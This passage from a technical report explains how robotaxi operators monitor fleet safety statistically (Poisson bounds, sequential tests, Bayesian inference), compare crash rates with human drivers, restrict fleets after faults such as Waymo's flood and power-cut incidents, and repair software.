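*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) also recommends attaching SPIs to claims to check the assumptions behind them. For example, a safety case might claim that a car asking for help at a dark traffic light gets a prompt answer. An SPI for that claim could require remote staff to answer 99 per cent of these requests within ten seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, remote staff would have missed this target as the queue of requests grew, even if no car had crashed.

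Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, went through UL 4600 clause by clause. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. It strongly recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with the harm that followed, so that engineers can correct the predictions. Companies must also record which version of the system produced each reading and consider whether a software update calls for new SPIs.

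An SPI can stay within its threshold while its claim is false. For example, a company that counts only the violations its own software recognises will miss the others. A large safety case also has too many claims to give each one an SPI. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators that check the other indicators. One of them raises an alarm when a loss occurs but no SPI lower down in the safety case has crossed its threshold. Engineers would then know that their SPIs have a gap, as they would if a school district's cameras caught violations that the company's indicators had missed.

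### What a clean record proves

Suppose an event happens at an average rate of λ per mile. In n miles a fleet should have λn events on average, but the actual number varies by chance. The Poisson model gives the probability of exactly k events:

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's assumptions: events do not happen simultaneously, the expected number of events grows in proportion to the amount of driving, and one event does not make another more likely. Fleets often break the last assumption, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes. Engineers can count such a cluster as one event; otherwise their estimates will look more certain than they are.

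Koopman gives the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that just meets this limit should average 0.2 incidents over 20 million kilometres. The Poisson formula gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one incident over that distance and a 1.8 per cent chance of two or more. One incident is therefore weak evidence that the fleet exceeds the limit, and two are strong evidence.

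The formula also shows what engineers can conclude when nothing has happened. With k = 0 it shrinks to e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, they set this probability to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

If a fleet has no events in n miles, the 95 per cent upper bound on its event rate is about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for encounters. After 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses and no violation, the upper bound is about 1 violation per 1,000 encounters.

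The rule requires far more driving when applied to deaths. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning in a widely cited report, *Driving to Safety*. There were about 1.09 deaths on American roads per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance an autonomous fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

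Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million at the end of March. At that rate, about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have reached RAND's figure in early July. But that figure is enough only if there have been no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The national average is also a poor comparison for a service that has driven mostly on city streets.

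Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, and it says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant comparison. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman said that comparison would take a billion miles. At RAND's average fatality rate for human drivers, there would be about 11 deaths over that distance, enough to detect a large improvement. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach a billion miles in early 2030, or sooner if its fleet grows. Growth matters a great deal, as Koopman's earlier estimate in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* shows. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, he thought it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver.

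### Detecting a rise in a fault rate

Engineers want to act on fleet data as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but if they run an ordinary significance test every day as new data arrive, they will eventually get a false alarm by chance. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test that allows for repeated looks at the data.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters a day with some situation, and a fault normally appears in 1 of every 10,000. Engineers want to know whether the rate has risen to 5 in 10,000. They expect 0.1 events a day at the normal rate and 0.5 at the raised rate. On a day with k events, they divide the probability of that number at the raised rate by its probability at the normal rate:

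[e^(−0.5) × 0.5^k] / [e^(−0.1) × 0.1^k] = 5^k × e^(−0.4)

Taking the natural logarithm gives the day's score, 1.609k − 0.4. Each event adds 1.609 to a running total, and each day subtracts 0.4.

The thresholds depend on how many errors the engineers will accept. If they accept a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real rise, they raise the alarm when the total reaches ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.595. They conclude that the rate is normal when it falls to −4.595. Between the two, they keep collecting data. Here is one possible run:

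| Day | Events so far | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | Continue |
| 3 | 2 | 2.02 | Continue |
| 6 | 3 | 2.43 | Continue |
| 7 | 4 | 3.64 | Continue |
| 9 | 5 | 4.45 | Continue |
| 10 | 5 | 4.05 | Continue |
| 11 | 6 | 5.26 | Alarm |

If the rate has risen, the total grows by an average of 0.5 × 1.609 − 0.4 = 0.405 a day. It ends at the upper threshold 99 per cent of the time and at the lower one 1 per cent of the time, so its average final value is (0.99 − 0.01) × 4.595 = 4.503. Dividing 4.503 by 0.405 gives an average detection time of about 11 days. If the rate is still normal, the total falls by an average of 0.239 a day and the test takes about 19 days on average to finish. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 35 days.

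The true average is about a day longer than 11 days, because the last event usually pushes the total past the threshold. The rate may also rise after the total has fallen well below zero, and the total would then take longer to reach the threshold. Engineers avoid this with CUSUM, a version of the test that resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. In this example, CUSUM with the same upper threshold would give a false alarm less than once a year on average.

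The test is designed to detect a rise of a particular size. If the rate only doubled, the fleet would have 0.2 events a day and the total would fall by an average of 0.078 a day, so the engineers would usually conclude that nothing had changed. They can run a second test for smaller rises, but it will take longer.

Engineers can find some faults from a single event, without statistics. If they replay a recording of the event and the software makes the same dangerous mistake every time, they have found a fault. Statistics then help them estimate how often the mistake will happen.

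### Watching many indicators at once

A company that follows ten kinds of event in five cities, for four software versions, has 200 rates to watch. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given month, the company should expect two false alarms that month. If the rates vary independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent.

The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of indicators. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across the 200 tests at 1 per cent limits each test to a false-alarm rate of 0.005 per cent. In Wald's test, this raises the upper threshold from 4.595 to 9.893 and lengthens the average detection time from 11 days to 24. During the extra 13 days, a fleet with the raised fault rate would have six or seven more events.

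A company can set alarm thresholds by the harm at stake, accepting more false alarms for faults that could kill someone. It can also limit the share of alarms that are false, which is a looser standard than trying to avoid every false alarm. Engineers can then treat the alarms as a list of cases to examine. If they notice a pattern while searching the data, they should test it on new data, because almost any pattern will look significant when tested on the events that suggested it.

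### Testing whether a repair worked

Suppose a fleet had 12 events in the 50 days before a repair and has had none in the x days since. If the repair did nothing and exposure stayed the same, each of the 12 events was equally likely to fall on any of the 50 + x days. The chance that a given event fell before the repair is 50/(50 + x), so the chance that all 12 did is:

(50/(50 + x))^12

If the repair had no effect, the chance of seeing 7 clean days is about 21 per cent, so a clean week could easily be luck. The chance falls to about 5 per cent after 14 clean days and below 1 per cent after 24. If one event occurs after the repair, the company has to wait about 23 days in all to reach 5 per cent. Rare faults take much longer to check. With only 3 events in the first 50 days, the company would need 86 clean days to reach 5 per cent.

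These figures assume that the fleet meets school buses as often after the repair as before, but this rate often changes. If the fleet met them half as often after the repair, perhaps because of a holiday, 14 days would count as 7, and the chance of a clean record without any improvement would rise back to 21 per cent. Engineers should therefore use the number of encounters in the formula instead of the number of days.

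*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adjusts California's records of autonomous vehicle collisions for miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was almost flat, while the number per million miles fell. The paper attributes the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. But the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so the data do not show that the vehicles became safer.

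A drop in reporting looks just like a successful repair. If the share of events that observers catch halves after a repair, the effect on the calculation is the same as halving the exposure. This could happen if a school district stopped reviewing its bus videos, or if a software update also changed the trigger that saved the clips. Conversely, news coverage of a fault can prompt more people to report it, so a repair that works may appear to have failed.

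The timing of the repair can also mislead, because companies tend to act after a cluster of events, and part of a cluster is often bad luck. Suppose the long-run average was 6 events in 50 days, but the company began work after an unlucky 50 days with 12. Even with no repair, the chance of 14 days without an event would be e^(−1.68), or about 19 per cent, instead of the 5 per cent that the formula gives. A longer period before the repair gives a fairer baseline. Better still, engineers can compare updated and unupdated vehicles over the same days, when both groups face the same traffic and public attention.

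### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash comparison of any robotaxi company. The latest version covers its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, of which 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. It includes crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, and excludes freeways.

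To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury figures to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that are not reported to the police. Both rates count vehicles involved in crashes. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with a human rate per crash would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

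| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

There were 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The figure for serious injury or death is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the reduction is at least 85 per cent under the Poisson model.

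Waymo is assessing itself, which weakens its evidence. Waymo responds that its data are public and that its methods have passed peer review, including in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, also supports Waymo's findings. The researchers read companies' reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent). Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent.

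The two studies agree on the direction but differ considerably in places. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human injury crash rate at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, while Waymo adjusted for these and for the busier streets where it drives. Waymo's injury rate there was 90 per cent below the human rate in its own study and about 76 per cent below it in theirs. Small samples also make some comparisons unreliable. For example, Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin, but their figure was based on two Waymo crashes.

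The human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and say that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment safe. Waymo replies that the average describes the driving its cars would replace. It also points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

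Critics also note that many robotaxis drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its cars. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell about as much as injuries did, so empty seats cannot explain most of the gap.

Comparisons with professional drivers are harder to settle. A New York report stated that Waymo had a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says this is wrong. According to Waymo, no public data allow a full comparison with taxis or ride-hailing drivers. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that one or two more would change its rate considerably.

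Waymo's results do not carry over to its competitors, most of which publish little or no mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry has no common yardstick for safety claims. Teoh and colleagues had to remove duplicate reports by hand and read every crash description, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location and to keep one clear record per crash. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

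### Why a low crash rate can hide a fault

Waymo's injury rate corresponds to about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. Chance alone could easily have put that count anywhere from about 157 to 211. If a new fault caused ten more injury crashes, the total would rise to 193, which is within that range, so nobody could detect the fault from the overall rate.

Many faults cause no crash, so they don't raise the rate. Waymo's cars could pass stopped school buses illegally without changing its injury figures. Koopman and Widen (2024) give the example of robotaxis that stop when they cannot handle a situation safely and then block emergency vehicles. Stopping lowers the risk of a collision but may make a patient wait longer for an ambulance. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they argue that deciding how safe is safe enough must involve far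 more than a comparison with a human driver.

To find a specific fault, engineers need a rate that matches it, such as violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Breaking crashes down by type helps a little. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. But each type has fewer events to compare. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that is not statistically significant.

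The overall rate also combines many software versions. Waymo explains that splitting its miles by release would weaken the statistics, and that it assesses each release separately before using it. Its published comparison is therefore good evidence of how its fleet has driven over several years, but much weaker evidence of how its newest software drives.

### Combining test results with field evidence

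Bayesian methods use what a company learned before release, which the methods so far ignore. Engineers begin with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and revise these probabilities as the fleet drives, which gives the posterior. They can then state the probability that the rate is below a limit. Classical confidence instead describes how unlikely a record as clean as the fleet's would be if the rate were above the limit.

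The conclusion of a Bayesian analysis can depend heavily on the prior, especially when few or no failures have occurred. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) limits this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate meets an ambitious target. The method then uses the prior that gives the most cautious conclusion among all those consistent with these beliefs.

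With no failures in n miles, the calculation is fairly simple. Let θ be the engineers' confidence beforehand that the rate is no higher than the target ε, and let p be the higher limit they want to prove. In the most cautious case, a good system only just meets the target and a bad one only just exceeds the limit. The probability that the system is within the limit is then:

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

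If the limit is RAND's human death rate and the target is a rate 100 times lower, engineers who start with 90 per cent confidence that the system meets the target need about 69 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent sure that it is within the limit. They need about 273 million if they start at 50 per cent, and about 477 million if they start at 10 per cent. Good evidence from before release can therefore greatly reduce the miles needed, but starting with too much confidence leads to false assurance. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on how similar systems with similar checks turned out.

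The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, so after a major software change it is unclear how far the old miles still count. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists another common approach, software reliability growth models, which project a trend in failures into the future. Researchers have applied these models to disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider such projections useful for planning but warn against basing safety decisions on them.

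Field data can also show where a company should test more. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, divide driving into classes of similar situations. If the software passes t tests in a class without failing, they estimate its chance of failure there as 1/(2 + t). They then weight each class by how often the fleet meets it and by how likely and severe an accident would be.

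Suppose the software has passed 898 tests on ordinary streets and 98 on steep, narrow ones, and 10 per cent of its driving is on the steep ones. Leaving severity aside, the estimated failure rate is 0.9/900 + 0.1/100, or 2 per 1,000. The fleet then expands to a hilly city where half the driving is on steep streets. The estimate rises to about 5.6 per 1,000, although the software has not changed and no car has failed. About 250 more successful tests on steep streets would bring it back to 2 per 1,000.

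## Restricting a fleet before the cause is known

Engineers may need weeks to find out why a car made a mistake and correct the software. Until then, other cars in the fleet can encounter the same situation, so the company has to decide how they should operate. It can do this without knowing the cause. For example, if it knows only that its cars make mistakes near floodwater, it can keep them away from places that flood.

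### Sorting the reports

Reports of mistakes come from the cars' own triggers, remote staff, passengers and the police. The company's first job is to triage them, or sort them by urgency. The harm expected before a repair is ready is a better guide to urgency than the number of reports. This expected harm is the number of events per day, times the days until the repair, times the chance that an event injures someone.

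Waymo took 18 days to install its school bus hotfix (a software change released outside the normal schedule) in every car after deciding to release it. If a fault makes one car in the fleet brake needlessly every two days, and 1 in 100 of these events injures someone, an operator should expect 9 events and 0.09 injuries during a repair of that length. If another fault sends one car into floodwater each month, and half of these events injure someone, the operator should expect 0.6 events and 0.3 injuries. The floodwater fault is more urgent because it is expected to cause more injuries, even though it is 15 times rarer.

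The chance of injury is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If 12 events have injured nobody, the chance of injury per event could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Staff therefore also have to consider what could have happened in those events.

Engineers also replay the event by feeding the recorded sensor data to the same software on a computer. If the software makes the same mistake, they can rule out causes such as a worn brake. They can then run the recording through older versions to see when the fault began. Replay becomes less reliable once the software chooses a different path from the one the car took, because the recording doesn't show what the sensors would have detected along that path. From that point, engineers need a simulation.

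The next step is to work out which other cars share the fault. Waymo does this using its records of which software each car runs and whether it can drive without a human. Its school bus recall covered only cars with software from a period of about eleven weeks, because one release had introduced the fault. Its recall over flooded roads covered systems dating back to March 2022, which suggests that the weakness had existed for years.

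If the likely harm is small, the company can keep the cars running and watch for more events. If the likely harm is larger and the fault appears only in certain conditions, the company can keep the cars from driving in those conditions. It has to consider stopping the fleet when the possible harm is serious and nobody can tell where the fault will appear next.

### Who decides at Waymo

According to Waymo's recall filings, its Field Safety Committee decides on urgent software changes and limits on driving, and its Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. In the school bus case, according to the filing published by NHTSA, the committee ordered the hotfix on 30 October 2025 and began analyzing how much risk the fault added. The board decided to conduct a recall on 2 December, when every car already had the new software. The information it reviewed included how often human drivers pass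 school buses illegally.

The committee can also act before anyone knows the cause. Waymo told NHTSA that the committee restricted freeway driving on 19 May 2026 until engineers could identify the root causes of a series of errors, and that the board asked for more information and did not decide on a recall until 8 June.

It makes sense to decide whether to restrict a fleet separately from whether to file a recall. A company can easily reverse a restriction, so it can impose one on weak evidence, but it will want to understand the problem better before it files a recall. If Waymo had waited for the board's decision before restricting freeway driving, its cars would have used freeways for another 20 days.

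The filings contain no threshold for how many events, or how serious a risk, the committee needs before it acts, so outsiders cannot check whether it applies the same standard each time. Even if people pass school buses more often than robotaxis do, restricting the robotaxis may still be worthwhile if it prevents most of their violations with little disruption to service.

### The restrictions available

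The table gives rough estimates for a company that owns its cars.

| Restriction | Time to take effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closing roads on the cars' maps | Same day | Detours and lost pick-up points |
| Limits on weather or speed | Same day | Slower trips, or no service in heavy rain |
| Time windows | Same day | Lost trips at busy hours |
| Removing a type of road, such as freeways | Same day | Much longer trips across a city |
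| Bringing back safety drivers | Weeks for a large fleet | Training and wages |
| Suspending service | Minutes to order, hours to clear the roads | All fares in the area |

The first four are quick because they change where and when the cars drive but not how they drive, so engineers have less to test. Each works only if the company can recognise the dangerous condition in advance. For example, a map exclusion suits a fault caused by one junction's confusing layout, but not a fault that could appear on any street.

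A lower speed gives the car more time to react and shortens its braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. With firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 32 metres to stop from 40 mph but 12.5 metres from 25 mph. A five-mile trip would take 12 minutes at 25 mph instead of 7.5 at 40 mph. But a car driving at 25 mph on a 40 mph road can surprise the drivers behind it, so it may be safer to close the road to the fleet.

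Time-limited restrictions suit faults that depend on the time of day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, after the school bus violations in Austin, Waymo was asked to halt operations around schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo's recall filing describes a software change but no such pause. A limit only near schools would also have missed many encounters with school buses, which stop throughout the neighbourhoods they serve.

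A narrow restriction can fail where a broader one would work. On 6 November 2026, Waymo updated its software to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, but three cars entered such lanes a few days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Rivers reported that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a fix.

A safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. This lets the company keep collecting data on the fault, but a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would need 5,000 eight-hour shifts daily. Drivers who rarely intervene also tend to stop paying attention. Waymo does not mention bringing safety drivers back in its filings on the school bus, flood and freeway faults. Using them is probably more practical for testing a repair on a few cars than for protecting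 a whole fleet.

A company can also keep its cars driving but stop carrying passengers. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that Waymo did this in San Antonio in May 2026 after the floods there. The restriction protects passengers, but not people in other cars or on foot.

### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into Salado Creek, and it took days to recover, according to KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but a passenger could have drowned.

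The sensors had detected the water, so the fault was in how the car responded. Waymo said that on higher-speed roads its cars tended to slow for a flooded lane but not stop. A rule to stop for all water would have made the cars stop at harmless puddles, so a full repair needed a better way to judge which water they could cross.

By the end of the same day, Waymo had restricted all 3,791 affected cars. It changed their maps and added weather controls to keep them away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. On 24 April the Safety Board decided on a recall, and the final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed its report in early May. Waymo's chronology begins with the event on 20 April, although Texas Public Radio reported that floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier that month.

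At first, the restrictions did not disrupt service in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Local News Matters (2026). On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the company still had to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

Nine days later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the evening rush hour. One empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck, and the water stopped others for a time. Rachael Knudsen, a passenger who works for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, told the newspaper (2026) that her car got stuck three times and that her 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she told a television station the car did not slow as much as she expected before it hit one pool of water.

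Waymo said that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued an advisory, and that such alerts were only one of the inputs it used. The storm showed a weakness of any restriction based on weather. Waymo wants its cars to avoid deep water, but it can only predict rain and look up which roads tend to flood. Some floods are not caused by rain, and Waymo did not answer when the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a burst water main. The April limits also applied to higher-speed roads, but Knudsen's car first got stuck in a church parking lot.

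Waymo responded with a much broader restriction. It suspended service in Atlanta, and on 22 May it also suspended service in Austin, Dallas and Houston because of the weather forecast. Claims Journal (2026) reported that San Antonio had been without service since late April. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that Waymo was also working on further software changes for flooded roads.

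Service in Atlanta resumed after a week. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called this premature and told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that companies should have to show their cars can handle bad weather before carrying passengers. Her work gives her an interest in the matter, but the week without service was too short to find out how the cars would cope with the next flood.

The next serious test came during a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend service until about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. By then water had disabled one car, and another had stopped in front of a manhole spouting water. The car in San Antonio should have stopped too. But in San Francisco the stopped car blocked one of the few lanes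 that traffic could still use, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026).

Five days later Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service before the next storm. It cited the forecast, unusually high tides and official safety advice, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Seven months after the first restrictions, Waymo was still handling severe floods by taking its cars off the road. It may already have had a software repair by then, since the city was asking everyone to avoid unnecessary travel, which could also explain the suspension.

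### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

When a car is unsure what to do, it can request remote assistance, in which staff answer its questions or give it guidance from a distance. Waymo's cars send these staff live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors detect, according to a Verge report, *Waymo san francisco power outage*. The car may have to wait for an answer before it moves on.

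This works well when a few cars at a time have unusual problems. On 20 December 2025, many cars had the same problem at once. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights failed across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark signals with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that some cars froze with passengers on board.

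In its account, Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the power cut. It said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but it did not report how many cars had stalled or how long they had waited for answers, so the count cannot show how often the system failed.

A simple calculation shows how a queue can immobilise most of a fleet. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote staff, who need one minute per request and can therefore answer 600 an hour. On a normal day each car asks for help once every two hours. That makes 400 requests an hour, and cars rarely wait long. In a power cut each moving car asks every 20 minutes, or three times an hour. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue grows until the number of cars still moving, m, produces only as many requests as the staff can answer:

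3 × m = 600, so m = 200

The other 600 cars are standing still, and each waits about an hour for an answer. With twice as many staff, 400 cars would be waiting, for about 20 minutes each. The company would need at least 40 staff to keep every car moving, four times as many as on a normal day. Hiring in proportion to the fleet does not solve the problem, because a fleet five times as large, with five times the staff, would have 3,000 cars standing in the same streets.

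Reducing the number of requests works better. If each car went back to asking once every two hours, the original ten staff could clear the queue. Waymo took this approach and began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. But people then check fewer of the cars' decisions, so the software has to be right more often on its own.

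Staff also need a working connection to the cars. The Verge points out that camera views take up a lot of bandwidth, which may be scarce in a power cut. It found no figures for how many remote staff Waymo has, though the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited the remote assistance programme against industry practice the month before. Waymo has since relied on remote staff for more tasks. Its freeway remedy in June 2026 gave them more ways to help cars that enter construction zones.

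### When stopping adds to the danger

A car that stops when it is unsure is less likely to hit someone, but other drivers can still hit it, and it may block the road. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that Waymo's cars obstructed main roads during the power cut and, according to at least one city official, also obstructed emergency vehicles. The passengers trapped on Wuhan's elevated roads in March 2026 could not simply get out and walk away.

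Even pulling over can go wrong. Knudsen's car in Atlanta first got stuck because it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded place. A car needs to find a spot out of traffic where its passengers can leave safely, and that is hardest in the emergencies that make stopping necessary.

The same problem arises when a company suspends service, because the cars on the road still have to go somewhere. In San Francisco, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Returning them all at once would have added to the traffic and probably caused another burst of requests to the remote staff as the cars crossed intersections where the signals were out. Service resumed the next day, according to Ars Technica's *Power outage paralyzes Waymo robotaxis when traffic lights go out*.

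A long suspension also reduces safety if people drive instead. Waymo's fleet covers about 3.85 million miles a week, and by the company's own figures its cars are in 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human-driven cars. If people drove all those miles themselves for a week, about 12 more cars would be in crashes that injured someone. The real number would be lower, because some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, and nobody would replace the miles that robotaxis drive empty. Even so, parking the whole fleet may not be the cautious choice, especially when the company can exclude the dangerous conditions and keep the rest of the service running.

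Suspending service in advance avoids most of the trouble with stopping. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, when few people were travelling. But this requires a forecast, and power cuts and earthquakes usually come without one. Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings want stricter permit conditions for companies whose fleets pass a certain size, so that those companies are prepared for many cars failing at once. Koopman regarded the power cut as only a warning and said that the same failure during an earthquake would have caused real trouble, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025).

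## Changing the software and releasing it to the fleet

Engineers can work on the repair while a restriction keeps cars away from a fault, but the repair can cause a regression. In 2025 Volvo sent some of its cars an update to correct a faulty rear-view camera. According to NHTSA, that update could leave a car without brakes after a long coast downhill. To prevent regressions, engineers reproduce the original fault, test the change in many other situations and release it to a few vehicles first.

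### Finding and reproducing the cause

If a replay repeats the car's mistake, engineers can find the faulty component by correcting one component's output at a time. Suppose a car failed to stop for a pedestrian. Engineers replace the perception software's list of objects with a list that people have checked and rerun the rest of the software. If the car now plans to stop, perception was at fault. If it still drives on, they do the same with the predicted movements and then examine the planner.

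Some faults depend on the state of the car's computer, so a replay of the sensor data may not show them. On 23 October 2021 Tesla released new driver-assistance software to 11,728 cars in an early-access programme, and by the next morning drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla attributes the fault to a lost connection between two chips that could occur when one woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks on that chip then ran irregularly and sometimes calculated negative speeds for other vehicles. A replay on a computer that was already awake would probably have looked normal. Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault reliably by that evening, whereas Volvo needed 29 days from the first report of its brake fault.

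A single reproduced event is a poor test because a repair may work only for that exact scene. Engineers therefore vary the weather, the route and the positions of other road users while keeping the original cause of the failure. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this for crashes and other failures in a simulator. The model first summarises the cause, for example that another road user partly blocks the car's route and the car does not slow down enough. It then proposes variations, which fixed rules turn into valid simulator files. People check whether each resulting failure has the same cause.

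In one case, a language model told only that the car had collided produced a scene in which the car ran a red light, which tests a different fault. Cao and colleagues found that giving the model the cause raised the share of variations that clearly preserved that cause by 6.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.104). When they also counted borderline cases, the gain was 10.6 points (p = 0.011). Variations in which the car does not fail are also useful, because they show engineers where the fault stops.

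### Why a learned component is harder to repair

An engineer can usually find the line of code that contains a written rule, change it and work out which situations the change affects. A neural network has no such line because its behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nearly all of them contribute to every decision. Engineers repair a network by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the correct behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts parameters that the network also uses elsewhere, so the network may start to fail in situations it used to handle, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

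In the last moments before a crash, no decision can prevent it, so the network learns little from training on those frames. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) finds earlier moments when the car could still have recovered and trains the network to choose a different action there.

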